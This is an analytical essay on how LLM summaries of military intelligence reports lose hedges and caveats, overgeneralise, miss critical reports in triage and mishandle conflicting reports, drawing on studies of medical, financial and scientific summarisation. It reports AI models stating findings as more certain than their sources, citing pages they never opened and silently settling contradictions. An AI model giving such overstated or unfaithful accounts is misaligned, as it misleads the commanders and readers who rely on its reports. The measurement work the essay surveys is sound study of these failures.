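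When Lee and colleagues had four LLMs summarize the same documents, summaries from any two of them led to the same decision about 75 percent of the time on average. Some models' summaries raised forecasts and others lowered them. A headquarters that replaces Claude with ChatGPT may therefore see its assessments change even though nothing in the field has.

All these flips are changes in a model's judgment, and nobody measured what human analysts would have decided. The only check against real outcomes comes from a separate trial in which Lee and colleagues used a commercial stock-forecasting product. By their figures, forecasts based on plain summaries tracked actual share returns about an eighth less well than forecasts based on the full documents, while those based on the repaired summaries did 8.3 percent better. Some departures from the source evidently help, presumably because a long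 filing also contains a lot of distracting material.

### Claims that grow

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of what summaries leave out. The best-known study of widened scope is Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts, which were abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals, and looked for three ways in which a conclusion can grow:

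- A statement about particular people becomes a statement about a whole category. "Among the patients in this trial" turns into "patients".
- The past tense becomes the present. A drug that "reduced" pain in a trial now "reduces" pain.
- A finding becomes advice. One abstract offered support for using the Mediterranean diet in heart patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered".

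The second change matters far more in military reporting than in medicine, because a drug that worked last year probably still works, but four vehicles that were at a ford at 05:40 may have left by noon. A reader told that "four vehicles are at the ford" has no reason to suspect that they have moved.

The next table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of the summaries made from them, contained at least one broad conclusion of these kinds. The last column shows the results when the prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

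| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee subtract the originals' 20 from each figure to get overgeneralization rates of 26 to 73 percent for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models they tested it on (odds ratio 1.90, 95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). They suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but acknowledge that this is untested. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, cut the odds by 76 percent, but ordinary chat windows don't usually offer that setting.

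They also provide a human baseline, which the ship case lacks. They compared LLM summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the LLM summaries as for the experts' summaries, which did not differ significantly from the articles. But those experts were writing about their own field for their peers, and a tired watch officer might do much worse.

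The study identifies broader sentences by their wording, and many of them are probably true. Longer summaries also have more room for such sentences, and the analysis doesn't adjust for length. The finding that Claude's summaries were no broader than the originals is weaker than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the count from 20 to 40 and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

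This result covers models from 2025 and earlier, and no one appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models. In follow-up work on possible causes, *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and two leading LLMs interpret sentences with no stated quantity, such as "children like sweets". It suggests that LLMs may write overly broad summaries because they give such sentences a wider meaning than the scientists who wrote them intended.

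*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest test of newer models, but it studies a harder task, in which an LLM searches for documents and writes a long report that cites them. For each main conclusion, one program collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An LLM judge then rated the conclusion from 1 (fair) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), with 3 meaning materially overstated.

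All seven systems overstated at least 22 percent of their conclusions on every set of questions. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the best, at about a quarter, while Claude Opus 5.5 overstated roughly half and Google's Gemini Deep Research overstated 85 to 93 percent. The recurring faults closely match merged claims and widened scope, as models combined separate findings into a conclusion that no document tested and dropped the conditions under which a result held. These percentages could be too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62 percent of the judge's verdicts of 3 or more in a sample. The two human annotators also often disagreed with each other.

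The two studies would lead a headquarters to choose different vendors' models. Claude stayed closest to its sources in the first study, where ChatGPT strayed from them, but OpenAI's models did best in the second. The studies can both be right because they used different tasks and model versions, and a vendor's reputation for faithfulness may not hold for its next release.

Singha Roy and colleagues also found that much of the overstatement occurred because the systems had opened few of their own sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 percent of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent, and both relied on search results for the rest. When the researchers put the full documents in the prompt and added instructions to match each claim to the evidence, overstated conclusions fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet. Neither change alone reduced overstatement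 nearly as much. Specific instructions can therefore help, even though "do not introduce any inaccuracies" backfired on older models. But a military assistant that searches an archive and passes on snippets would still miss any caveat a few paragraphs further down.

### How far this carries over to intelligence reports

Company filings are a reasonable stand-in for intelligence reports because both combine headline claims with qualifications, are too long for their readers, and inform a judgment with a few possible answers. In both, the passages that are easiest to cut explain how far to trust the rest. The same is true of scientific papers. LLMs summarize news articles well but have more trouble with papers because a good summary must preserve details of method, according to the University of Virginia's *Efficient Scientific Summarization Through Frontier LLM Distillation* (2026). The equivalent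 in an intelligence report is the description of the source, including who saw the vehicles, from how far away, and in what light.

Policy briefs are an even closer comparison, since their writers turn technical findings into something an official can act on. *Sci2Pol* (2025) tested LLMs on writing such briefs from scientific papers. The models often gave numerical effects and named affected groups that weren't in the papers. When used to check claims, they often accepted overstated ones as fully supported. The military equivalent would be one LLM inventing a casualty estimate and a second approving it.

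The differences between company filings and military reports affect the rates of error more than the kinds. Lee and colleagues compressed filings to about a twenty-fifth of their length. An eighty-word patrol report needs little compression and should lose less, but a theater summary drawn from hundreds of reports needs at least as much as a filing. Big companies' filings are also polished, and LLM training data includes a great many of them. Patrol reports are full of abbreviations and half-sentences and mostly stay off the web, which probably makes unsupported and merged claims more likely. Intelligence products also use set terms for likelihood and confidence, which none of these studies tested.

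The largest difference is in the decision-makers. Lee and colleagues told their decision models to ignore everything except the text. A brigade commander has a map and yesterday's reports, and can radio the patrol to ask about the fuel. But a commander who has expected an attack for a week may take "fuel deliveries have doubled" as proof that one is coming. Outside knowledge could raise or lower the flip rate, so 31.5 percent is not a reliable estimate for military decisions.

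An armed force could find its own figure with a fairly small experiment. It could give some officers the full text of a few hundred archived reports, give others an LLM's summaries, and compare their decisions. It would also need to measure how often officers disagree when they all have the full text, and that baseline rate may well be higher than 7 percent.

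## What happens to likelihood and confidence wording

Suppose an analyst writes, "The 4th Brigade is likely running short of fuel. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests on one deserter's account." The first sentence gives a likelihood, meaning how probable the analyst thinks the shortage is. The second gives analytic confidence, meaning the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. A summary that reads "The 4th Brigade is running short of fuel" omits both. It still names the right brigade and problem, so a reader who compares only the facts would find little wrong.

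### Why analysts state two kinds of doubt

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, use a coin toss to distinguish likelihood from confidence. An analyst can be highly confident that the odds of heads are one in two, because examining the coin more closely will hardly change that estimate. The same analyst might also put the chance of a coup this year at one in two, but based on a couple of rumors, and one good report could move that estimate to 20 or 80 percent.

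A commander deciding whether to act or wait needs to know both the likelihood and the confidence level. The likelihood is the figure to use if the decision can't wait. Low confidence means that figure could easily change, so it may be worth sending a drone to look at the brigade's fuel trucks before acting.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the vocabulary. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives analysts two interchangeable sets of terms for seven bands of likelihood:

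| Likelihood | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Neither set includes "possible", "may" or "could", so a model that rewrites "likely" as "may" moves the claim off the scale. Dropping the word also moves it off the scale, because the claim then reads as certain and the scale stops at 99 percent. Some apparently stylistic changes also alter the estimate. For instance, replacing "very likely" with "probable" lowers it by one band.

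ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. This makes the full report clearer, but it also lets a summarizer cut the sentence containing the confidence level without changing the main claim. The one-fact-per-bullet rule similarly separated caveats from claims in the company summaries.

Analysts don't always follow the system themselves. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the official scale. Friedman and Zeckhauser found that the main findings of a 2007 US estimate on Iran's nuclear program used "confidence" 19 times to express probability, and never gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same judgment. Readers of its judgment "with moderate confidence" that Iran had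 not restarted its weapons program couldn't tell whether the chance of a restart was nearer 20 percent or 60.

The 2015 rule against mixing the two was meant to end such confusion. The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, concluded in a paper completed in about 2019 that it had not. Agencies still disagreed about what confidence levels measure, and analysts seemed to default to "moderate" for most products. If nearly every judgment is labeled "moderate", a summary loses little by omitting the label but more by omitting the explanation that follows it, such as "because it rests on one deserter's account".

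### Grading the source and the information

Before analysts reach a judgment, the people who collect reports usually grade each one with a letter for the source and a number for the information. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, called this code standard among military attachés as early as 1964. In the version that NATO forces use, the grades mean roughly the following:

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
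|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Any reliability letter can go with any credibility number. A report from a habitual liar would be graded E1 if aerial photographs confirmed it. F6 means that neither the source's reliability nor the report's accuracy can be judged, though it looks like the worst possible grade. A first-time source with a plausible story, like the deserter, might get F3. If an LLM rewrites F3 as "an unreliable source", it reports a negative judgment of the deserter when F means that their reliability can't be judged.

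### How "likely" becomes "is"

In this invented example, the judgment about fuel passes through two summaries:

| Version | Text | What it conveys about doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's report | "The 4th Brigade is likely running short of fuel. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests on one deserter (F3), who left the unit nine days ago." | A 55–80% chance, on thin and aging evidence |
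| Intelligence summary | "The 4th Brigade is likely running short of fuel." | A 55–80% chance, on evidence of unknown quality |
| Commander's slide | "4th Brigade short of fuel" | Nothing |

A commander who reads the slide may assume that the 4th Brigade can't drive far and leave a flank lightly defended. But the analyst's estimate leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance that the brigade has enough fuel. Five more words would have prevented the misunderstanding: "4th Brigade likely short of fuel (one deserter, low confidence)".

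A summary can also overstate the odds while keeping every hedge. Suppose that the enemy can cross a river only if a damaged bridge-layer works and the water falls by Friday. An analyst puts each at 70 percent and considers them independent, meaning that neither outcome affects the chance of the other. The chance of both is

$$0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$$

Each condition is "likely", but the crossing requires both and has only a "roughly even chance". An LLM that merges the two sentences into "The enemy will likely be able to cross" reuses the analyst's word but raises the estimate for the crossing by one band, to "likely". If the crossing also requires a third condition at 70 percent, its chance falls to 34 percent, which is "unlikely".

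If the two conditions aren't independent, the chance of both could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. With only the word "likely" to go on, the range is even wider. Two independent "likely" conditions could have a joint chance as low as 30 percent (if each is 55 percent likely) or as high as 64 percent (if each is 80 percent likely). Neither a person nor a model can calculate the joint chance properly from the words alone.

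### People read the words differently and lose them too

The search for a fixed vocabulary goes back to a misunderstanding in 1951. That March, a US estimate called a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent, who had helped to approve the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, but the official had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

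Kent drew up a table assigning odds to five terms, with "probable" meaning 75 percent, give or take about 12 points. Kent also wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted on literary grounds. Wark surveyed usage at about the same time in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement over other terms.

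Readers still disagree about how much certainty a text expresses. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 129 people compare pairs of texts and judge which one expressed more certainty. Agreement was weak, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ODNI's percentages can settle such disagreements among readers who know them, but only if the text keeps ODNI's terms.

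People also understated doubts in summaries long before LLMs. The best-known case is the October 2002 US estimate that Iraq was continuing its programs to build weapons of mass destruction, which proved wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser counted 42 paragraphs supporting that assessment at the start of the Key Judgments, the estimate's executive summary. The objection that the evidence for a nuclear program wasn't compelling was easy to see but got only a two-paragraph box at the end. If an LLM summarized those 44 paragraphs in 20 bullets and divided the space proportionally, the objection would get less than one bullet.

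The public version, which the CIA released the same month, deleted a hedge. The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs, and the public one began "Iraq has continued". But the classified estimate used confidence levels without explaining them, according to the National Intelligence University.

### A model's own doubt is a separate matter

If a patrol reports "possibly four vehicles", an LLM's summary should keep "possibly" even if the model has no uncertainty about what the report says, because the doubt is the patrol's. If an officer instead asks a chatbot how many vehicles the enemy has, the answer "possibly four" looks the same but may express the model's own uncertainty, or may just be a common turn of phrase. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief suggests asking an LLM for the likelihood of an event and comparing its answer with the analysts' findings.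 The comparison could start a useful argument, but the answer needs to be labeled as the model's, or the next summary may present it as the analysts' judgment.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model's hedges at least track its own uncertainty. They had 13 LLMs answer questions from 11 datasets and use hedges when uncertain. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence *s*, they sampled *K* more answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted it:

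$$\text{confidence}(s) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of answers that contradict } s}{K}$$

They then averaged this figure over all the sentences in which a model used a given hedge. If a model wrote "probably" in three sentences with internal confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the value of its "probably" would be 0.7. This test is generous because it only requires a model to use "probably" consistently, not as people do.

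Most models did poorly on this test. Liu and Cohan used a hedge's value on one dataset to predict GPT-5's internal confidence on other questions. Their predictions were off by 0.11 on average within the same dataset and by 0.26 on a different one, an error larger than the width of most of ODNI's bands. Much of the apparent stability in how models ranked their hedges came from counting "no hedge" as one of the expressions. Without it, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. So whether a chatbot hedges at all gives some information, but its choice of "likely" over "possibly" gives much less.

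In the ship report described earlier, even if the chatbot did write "possibly" about the nuclear components, the word would therefore have been a poor guide to how strong the evidence was.

Sometimes an LLM has to put another system's numbers into words, as it might in Maven. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) simulated this task in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, using invented predictions about floods, cancer, restaurants and other subjects. They gave nine LLMs sets of 100 probabilities, as if from a forecasting program. Each set had a most likely value *m* and a hypothetical sample size *k*, which controls how tightly the probabilities cluster. With *m* at 0.65, the probabilities typically vary by about 7 percentage points either way when *k* is 50, and by about 1.5 when *k* is 950. Both forecasts have the same most likely value, but the second is much firmer, rather like a judgment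 of "likely" made with high confidence instead of low.

The models had to choose one of seven phrases for likelihood and one of seven for certainty. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored each model against its own usage, so a model that called 0.65 "likely" and 0.75 "unlikely" lost points. The models mostly gave the same answer when asked again, but they often put the phrases in the wrong order, and they did substantially worse on certainty than on likelihood. Supplying *m* and *k* directly, so that the models had nothing to calculate, didn't solve the problem. The result is a reason to print the number next to the word, although six of the nine models were small (at most eight billion parameters) and a statistical spread isn't the same as the quality of a source.

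### Whether hedges survive a rewrite

For summaries of intelligence, the more important question is whether a model preserves the doubts expressed in its source. In *Aligning Uncertainty*, an early attempt to measure this, Kolagar and Zarcone (2024) annotated expressions of uncertainty in news articles, personal blogs and GPT-4's summaries of them, and proposed a way to score how well the summaries matched the sources. Later researchers have applied the idea to newer models and much larger collections of text.

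The test closest to a staff summary uses hospital notes. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) identified 9,184 medical findings in 1,200 clinical documents, along with the words that qualified them, such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia". They sorted the qualifiers into five levels: a firm "no", "probable", "possible", "unclear", and conditions that a doctor only wanted to check for. Three LLMs then each wrote summaries for the next clinician on duty, once with a plain request and once with an instruction to add nothing and keep hedged statements hedged.

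| Model | Findings kept in the summary | Kept findings at the same level | Kept findings stated as definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 55% | 43% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed | 68% | 63% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain | 50% | 46% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed | 62% | 63% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b, plain | 53% | 44% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b, instructed | 59% | 56% | 29% |

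With a plain request, each model dropped nearly half the findings and changed the degree of doubt in more than half of those it kept. Under a quarter of all the findings therefore reached the next clinician with their original degree of doubt (the product of the first two columns). With the instruction, that share rose to between a third and just over two-fifths. Models added hedging to only about 2 percent of the findings they kept. When the same models rewrote the notes for patients, they preserved even fewer hedges.

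The models drop hedges even though they seem able to recognize them. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the wording of single findings, it chose the right level 78 percent of the time. It was best at firm negatives and worst at "possible", which it had trouble telling apart from neighboring levels.

The share of findings that became definite may be too high. The five levels don't include "definitely present", and the benchmark keeps only one qualifier for each condition in a document. If a note says "possible pneumonia" on Monday and "pneumonia" after Tuesday's X-ray, a summary that reports pneumonia is correct but could count as an error. Also, a program extracted the findings, and reviewers judged 82 percent of a sample to be correct.

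Belem and colleagues took a different approach and compared whole sentences. They had LLMs rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, and a further model judged whether each rewrite sounded more certain than its source, less certain or the same. The judge agreed with the consensus of their human readers better than the average reader did. The headline measure, certainty distortion (CD), counts changes in both directions:

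$$\text{CD} = \frac{\text{rewrites that sound more certain} + \text{rewrites that sound less certain}}{\text{all rewrites}}$$

Five mostly small models changed the certainty of 38 to 64 percent of scientific findings when asked to paraphrase them, and 44 to 75 percent when asked to rewrite them as newspaper copy. Human-written news stories about the same findings differed in certainty only 24 percent of the time, though their writers weren't doing quite the same task. The models changed the certainty of 24 to 38 percent of radiology sentences. Most models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it.

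The direction isn't universal, however. The next table breaks down the results for the largest model that they tested from each of three companies:

| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

GPT-5.4 made the scientific findings sound less certain twice as often as more certain, but did the reverse with radiology sentences. Llama 3.3, an older open model, made radiology sentences sound less certain more often than more certain. Extra hedging is also distortion. A platoon may walk into a minefield if a summary changes "almost certainly a minefield" to "possibly a minefield".

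Larger models don't always do better. GPT-5.4 did better with radiology sentences than the smallest model in its family but worse than the middle one. Lowering the temperature setting has had mixed results. It made the summaries in Peters and Chin-Yee's study less prone to overgeneralize, but Belem and colleagues found that setting it to zero increased certainty distortion, mostly toward greater certainty. They also found no meaningful link between whether a model endorses a claim and whether it inflates that claim.

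When Belem and colleagues gave the models whole radiology reports, the rate fell to between 2 and 5 percent. Most of the apparent conflict with the hospital-note results probably comes from what each team counted. Du and colleagues counted only qualified findings, while Belem and colleagues counted every sentence they could match between report and rewrite, including the many with no hedge to lose. Belem and colleagues also hadn't checked that version of their method against human judgments. The share of hedges lost is more useful to a commander, who doesn't need to know how often unhedged statements such as "The bridge is 40 meters long" came through intact.

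### Which hedges go first

The patrol leader at the ford said, "hard to tell in this mist", where an analyst would write, "We cannot confirm the vehicle type". Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, found that LLM summarization affects these two styles differently. They had a small LLM summarize the transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe", "kind of" and "I wonder", became about four-fifths less frequent per word. Formal hedges, such as "in some cases" and "it is considered that", became slightly more frequent. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, so the summaries read more like polished explanations than simply more assertive versions of the transcripts.

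The change in tone came with more misleading videos being judged sound by a second LLM. It mistook 1 of the 64 misleading videos for a sound one when given the full transcripts, and 32 when given the summaries. The summaries also contained less emotion and more institutional and technical vocabulary, so lost hedges can't explain all of that increase. With the summaries, the second model was also more likely to call any video sound, including the ones that really were. The summarizer was a seven-billion-parameter model from 2024, so a current one might do better.

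Wake and colleagues also had an LLM copy out relevant sentences word for word, which left the rate of hedging unchanged. But in the sample they checked, the LLM missed more than three-quarters of the sentences it should have copied.

If the same pattern holds in English, the first report in a chain is the most likely to lose its hedges. Soldiers on the radio hedge in conversational language, while finished intelligence uses set phrases that may survive better. A summary of radio traffic could then sound like finished analysis even though no one had analyzed the traffic. Radiology reports are probably the best available stand-in for written field reports because they describe particular observations in graded terms, but doctors choose those terms more carefully than a patrol leader under fire. No published test appears to use reports written to ODNI's scale.

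Instructions to the model help only partly. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty, certainty distortion fell from 64 to 42 percent in news rewriting and from 51 to 40 percent in paraphrasing. The instructions also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, so a headquarters that tracked only the average change might conclude that it had solved the problem, even though about two in five rewrites still overstated or understated the certainty of their sources.

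## Choosing which reports are read and merging those that conflict

Headquarters receive more reports than their staffs can read, so a person or a program has to sort them by urgency or relevance. This triage decides which reports an officer reads first, or at all. If it passes over a report that the summary should have covered, the summary will be incomplete even if it keeps every hedge in the reports it does cover. Someone then has to merge the chosen reports into one account, and some of them will disagree.

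### The report nobody opens

An LLM can triage reports by labeling each one "critical" or "routine". It can also rank them, so that an officer reads down from the top until time runs out. In practice the two methods have much the same effect, because the reports ranked too low for the officer to reach go unread.

Recall is the share of critical reports that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged reports that really are critical:

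$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\text{critical reports flagged}}{\text{all critical reports}}, \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{\text{critical reports flagged}}{\text{all reports flagged}}$$

Suppose that a headquarters receives 10,000 reports a day, 20 of them critical, and that its system flags 200 reports with a recall of 95 percent. An average day looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
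| Critical | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Routine | 181 | 9,799 | 9,980 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is only 9.5 percent, but the filter is well worth using, since the staff reads 200 reports instead of 10,000 and still sees nearly all the critical ones. On average, one critical report a day goes unread. If the misses are independent of one another, at least one will occur on 64 percent of days ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). Even at 99 percent recall, the staff would miss a critical report about once every five days.

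If a vendor quotes accuracy instead of recall, the figure is nearly useless. The system in the table sorts 98.2 percent of reports correctly, but one that flagged nothing would sort 99.8 percent correctly.

Misses are harder to notice than false sentences. If a summary wrongly describes a bridge as intact, the sentence will pass in front of people who may have seen the bridge. An unread report gives nobody anything to object to. The staff could check a random sample of the rejected reports, but reading 500 of the 9,800 would give it only a 5 percent chance of finding the one that mattered. If an ambush follows, the natural conclusion is that there was no warning. (The unlinked note about the Minab school is a similar case.)

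User complaints can make this worse, because officers will complain about the 181 routine reports that wasted their morning but can't complain about the critical one they never saw. If the staff tunes the system in response, it will tend to flag fewer reports and miss more critical ones.

Triage software may still be worth using. An officer who read 200 reports at random would find a critical one less than half the time. Real staffs do much better than random because they sort by sender and urgency markings, but nobody seems to have published their recall either.

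### Do models and experts agree on what matters?

The 95 percent in the example is invented. No public test appears to measure how many critical military reports an LLM misses, so the evidence has to come from related tasks.

An AI writing a short summary has to decide what to keep. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how 13 LLMs do this by having them summarize medical abstracts, sections of scientific papers and meeting transcripts at lengths from 10 to 200 words. The content a model keeps in its shortest summaries indicates what it treats as most important. Eighteen experts separately rated how important it was for a summary to answer various questions about such texts. The models' choices had an average correlation of 0.24 with those ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.22 for a program that picked text at random.

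Physicians gave their top rating to a trial's significant statistical results, which the models mostly included only in longer summaries. Astrophysicists thought a study's broader context mattered little, because an expert can fill it in, but the models gave it high priority. A military summary with the same fault would keep "amid rising tensions along the river" and cut the number of vehicles.

The experts also disagreed with each other. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for astrophysics, so part of the gap reflects the lack of a right answer. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better. Two other results still raise concerns about triage. The models' priorities hardly changed between runs, so running the sort twice would catch few misses. And when the researchers asked the models to rate the questions directly, the ratings correlated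 only weakly (0.33) with what the models had kept. An LLM's stated criteria are therefore a poor guide to how it will sort.

A report's importance also depends on what the commander is about to do. A wire in a culvert is critical to a unit that will drive over it tonight but trivial to one leaving the area. Staffs handle this by listing the commander's critical information requirements, which are what the commander must know before making particular decisions. Including that list in the triage prompt seems sensible, but the staff should probably write it themselves.

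The closest public military test is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026). It gave twenty models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve staff documents, and asked for a mission analysis, the brief in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail items for grading the briefs. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, passed 62 percent. Across the main group of models, briefs passed 58 percent of the items answered in a single document and 33 percent of those a planner would have to infer. They scored lowest, at 31 percent, on the commander's critical information requirements.

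Six in ten of the failures were outright omissions, and fewer than one in fifty involved wrong or unsupported content. Some omission was inevitable because the test capped each brief at 3,000 words, but briefs under the cap covered the commander's information requirements just as poorly. There are no human-written briefs for comparison, so it is unclear whether the 62 percent result is bad or respectable by the standards of a real staff.

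An experiment with soldiers is more encouraging. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested deepCOM, a German tool that answers questions from a set of documents, summarizes them, and tags names and places. The 29 participants were soldiers on a master's course in intelligence, not working analysts. Each had half an hour to answer a commander's questions from 50 news articles about the 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria. All contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were directly useful.

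The fourteen soldiers with the AI functions averaged 18.2 points, compared with 11.5 for the fifteen who had only a keyword search. Seven experienced analysts supplied the model answers, with no time limit, and took nearly four hours on average. The AI group's estimates of likelihood were also closer to the analysts'. The clearest gains were on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people had been hurt. On questions that called for an argument, the AI group scored only slightly higher. That difference could be due to chance, but the groups were also too small to rule out a real benefit.

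deepCOM's search failed both trick questions, in which the right answer was that there was nothing to find. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed. None had, but the search gave a wrong answer anyway. In triage that fault would produce false alarms, which at least somebody reads. Nitzl and colleagues didn't record which useful articles each soldier missed, so the study shows that such a tool can help people in a hurry without giving its recall.

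### Merging reports that disagree

The Khan Shaykhun articles also contained two incompatible accounts. Western governments said the Syrian air force dropped the sarin, while Syria, Russia and Iran said it escaped when ordinary bombs hit an insurgent store. Any summary of all 50 articles has to deal with this conflict, and a model can do so without any indication to the reader.

A smaller case shows the options. Suppose that a headquarters has four reports about the same bridge:

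- A patrol drove across at 06:00 and saw no damage.
- A drone operator reports at 07:30 that the center span appears to be down.
- Two villagers, telephoned separately at 08:00, say that the bridge is fine.

| Merged text | What happened to the disagreement |
|---|---|
| "The east bridge is intact." | Three reports outvoted one, and the drone disappeared. |
| "The east bridge is damaged but passable." | The model split the difference. No source reported this. |
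| "Patrol crossed at 06:00. Drone showed center span apparently down at 07:30. Two villagers said at 08:00 that it was fine." | The reader can see it. |

The second version is probably the most dangerous, because it reads as if someone had weighed the evidence. The third is longer, but it lets the reader notice that the patrol and the drone may both be right, if the span fell between 06:00 and 07:30. The villagers may not have looked at the bridge since yesterday.

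There is decent evidence that LLMs drop minority views from summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test of 18 LLMs on 3,000 opinions that Americans had written about ten public questions, in which the summaries systematically underrepresented minority positions. A small model trained on people's ratings scored the summaries, and its scores matched individual ratings only moderately well (a correlation of about 0.48), so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its exact size. Summaries of conflicting scientific studies may similarly drift toward "spurious consensus", according to the literature review in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026).

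Losing a minority view does more harm in intelligence than in an opinion survey. If 5 percent of citizens oppose a policy, a summary that gives them 5 percent of the space represents them fairly. The lone drone report should get far more than a quarter of the space, because it may be the only one from a source that observed the bridge after 06:00. A summarizer that weights reports by counting them will give the drone report too little space, even if it counts correctly.

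How a model handles conflicting reports seems to depend partly on the prompt. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of conflicting historical narratives, found that ordinary requests for a summary encourage a model to resolve conflicts. Prompts that required the model to preserve conflicts led to significantly higher neutrality scores. A staff could adopt such a prompt today but would have to accept longer summaries.

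### What conflicting reports do to decisions

Even a model that receives the conflicting reports directly may handle them badly. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. In each scenario, a model acts as the tactical commander and drafts a course of action. Each plan can earn up to three points for choosing targets, three for allocating forces, two for timing and two for protecting the commander's own troops, and the total is rescaled to a 0–1 scale.

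Li and colleagues tested nine models in January and February 2026, first with complete information and then with degraded versions. In one version they deleted some of the sentences. In another they replaced some of the tactical facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest throughout, with 0.84 on complete information and 0.74 with 40 percent of the sentences missing, but only 0.48 when 40 percent of the intelligence was contradictory. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that can run on a laptop, fell from an already low 0.17 to 0.06. Li and colleagues report that the models tended to pick one line of reporting arbitrarily and ignore the contradiction.

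Part of this steep fall may come from missing information, because the conflicting reports replaced true facts and left even a perfect reader with less to work with. The fall to 0.74 roughly shows the effect of losing facts, and it suggests that most of the damage came from believing false ones. No human officers took the test, and their scores might have fallen just as far. The three LLMs that did the scoring were also among the models tested. The detailed check of LLM judges against human experts covered legal violations in 27 scenarios, not the quality of the tactics.

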